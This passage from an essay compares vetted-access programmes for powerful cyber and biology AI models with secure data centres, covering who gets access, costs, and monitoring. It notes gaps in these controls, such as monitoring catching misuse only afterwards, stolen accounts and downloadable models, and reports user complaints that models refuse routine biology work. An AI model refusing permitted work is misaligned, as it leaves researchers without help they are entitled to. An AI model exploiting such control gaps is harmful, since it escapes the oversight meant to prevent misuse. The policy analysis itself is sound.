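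OpenAI's security programme began in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By May it had a middle level for work such as analysing malicious software, and a top level for specialists who try to break into a system with its owner's permission. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the top level's model mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary one.

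Members of the public can't get at the confidential records in a secure data centre, because the agency never gives them out. But the ordinary GPT-5.5 already had most of the top-level model's abilities, so anyone who got past its safeguards could use those abilities without approval.

Anthropic was more selective with Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely because it is good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that only about 40 organisations were getting the model. A company can supervise 40 organisations more closely than thousands of individuals, but most people who defend smaller systems then can't use the model.

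OpenAI says that it monitors special-access users for abuse, but it gives few details of what it records. Daybreak members don't automatically get OpenAI's option to have no data kept, and those who have it must set up a separate safety process to use GPT-6 Cyber. Under the biology terms, the customer must do some of the monitoring by appointing someone to oversee access, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

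Staff at a secure data centre check each result before it leaves, whereas a vetted user of a model gets the answer immediately. Unless the model refuses the request, monitoring may therefore detect misuse only after the user has the information.

The published results mostly concern security. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6-Cyber with finding over 400 flaws in the core of one operating system, five or more in another that many mobile devices run on, and three critical ones in a popular database. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that a general model with Blue access performed best on a difficult test of exploiting a browser flaw within the standard limit of 300 turns. So even this lower level of access, which individuals can join, provides serious attacking skills.

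These results suggest that the models are useful to defenders, but they don't show how well the vetting works. To judge that, we would need to know how many applicants OpenAI turned away and how often approved users misused their access. For biology, OpenAI's terms list the permitted uses but give no results.

### Who pays for the gate

HIC says a request to move a model in or out often involves several of its teams and is likely to take longer than usual. Changing plans halfway through can add to the researcher's costs. Setting up the checks also costs money. DARE UK's *VISTA* describes a 14-month project that received £393,725 to test the SACRO tools for checking results at the Eastern England centre and to make other improvements there. DARE UK says the project allowed research that had not been feasible before.

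People without the backing of a large institution may be unable to get access. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, and only an organisation can sign the biology terms. A small laboratory may have no one to run the required controls on its own staff. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user complained that the company's tools had begun to block routine work such as correcting code and summarising results. The user thought trusted access was available only in the United States, or at least hard for individuals to get. Another post, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, argued that the restrictions further disadvantage scientists in countries such as Brazil, who already have less equipment.

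Two complaints can't show how many researchers have this problem. But the rules favour established institutions, and scientists they exclude have to use a model that may refuse to help with ordinary biology.

Applicants also depend on the gatekeeper's judgement. HIC can refuse any model, and OpenAI can suspend a biology customer at its sole discretion, without a refund. A secure centre has to satisfy the data's owners and data protection law, but an AI company writes its own rules on who counts as a legitimate scientist and can change them after giving notice.

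A gatekeeper can also let in the wrong person. A university post shows that someone has a reason to ask about viruses, but it doesn't rule out bad intentions. Anyone who steals an approved account also gets the same access as its owner. From June 2026, OpenAI therefore required individuals with access to its most permissive security models to use stronger account protection.

### Models that anyone can download

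Vetted access works only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can't recall it, check who is using it or see what they ask.

The same applies to a hospital model that leaves a secure centre as a file. A licence can forbid people to attack it, but the centre will probably never know if they do. Releasing a downloadable model is therefore much like publishing a table, because either has to be safe in the hands of anyone who might want it.

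Downloadable models also make other companies' vetting less effective. If a downloadable model can do the same dangerous work as a restricted one, an attacker can use it without applying for access, while honest researchers who prefer the restricted model must still be vetted.

A developer using removable modules like those of Roland and colleagues could keep the full model on its servers for vetted users and publish a version without the dangerous knowledge. But the public version would be safe only as long as nobody put the missing knowledge back.
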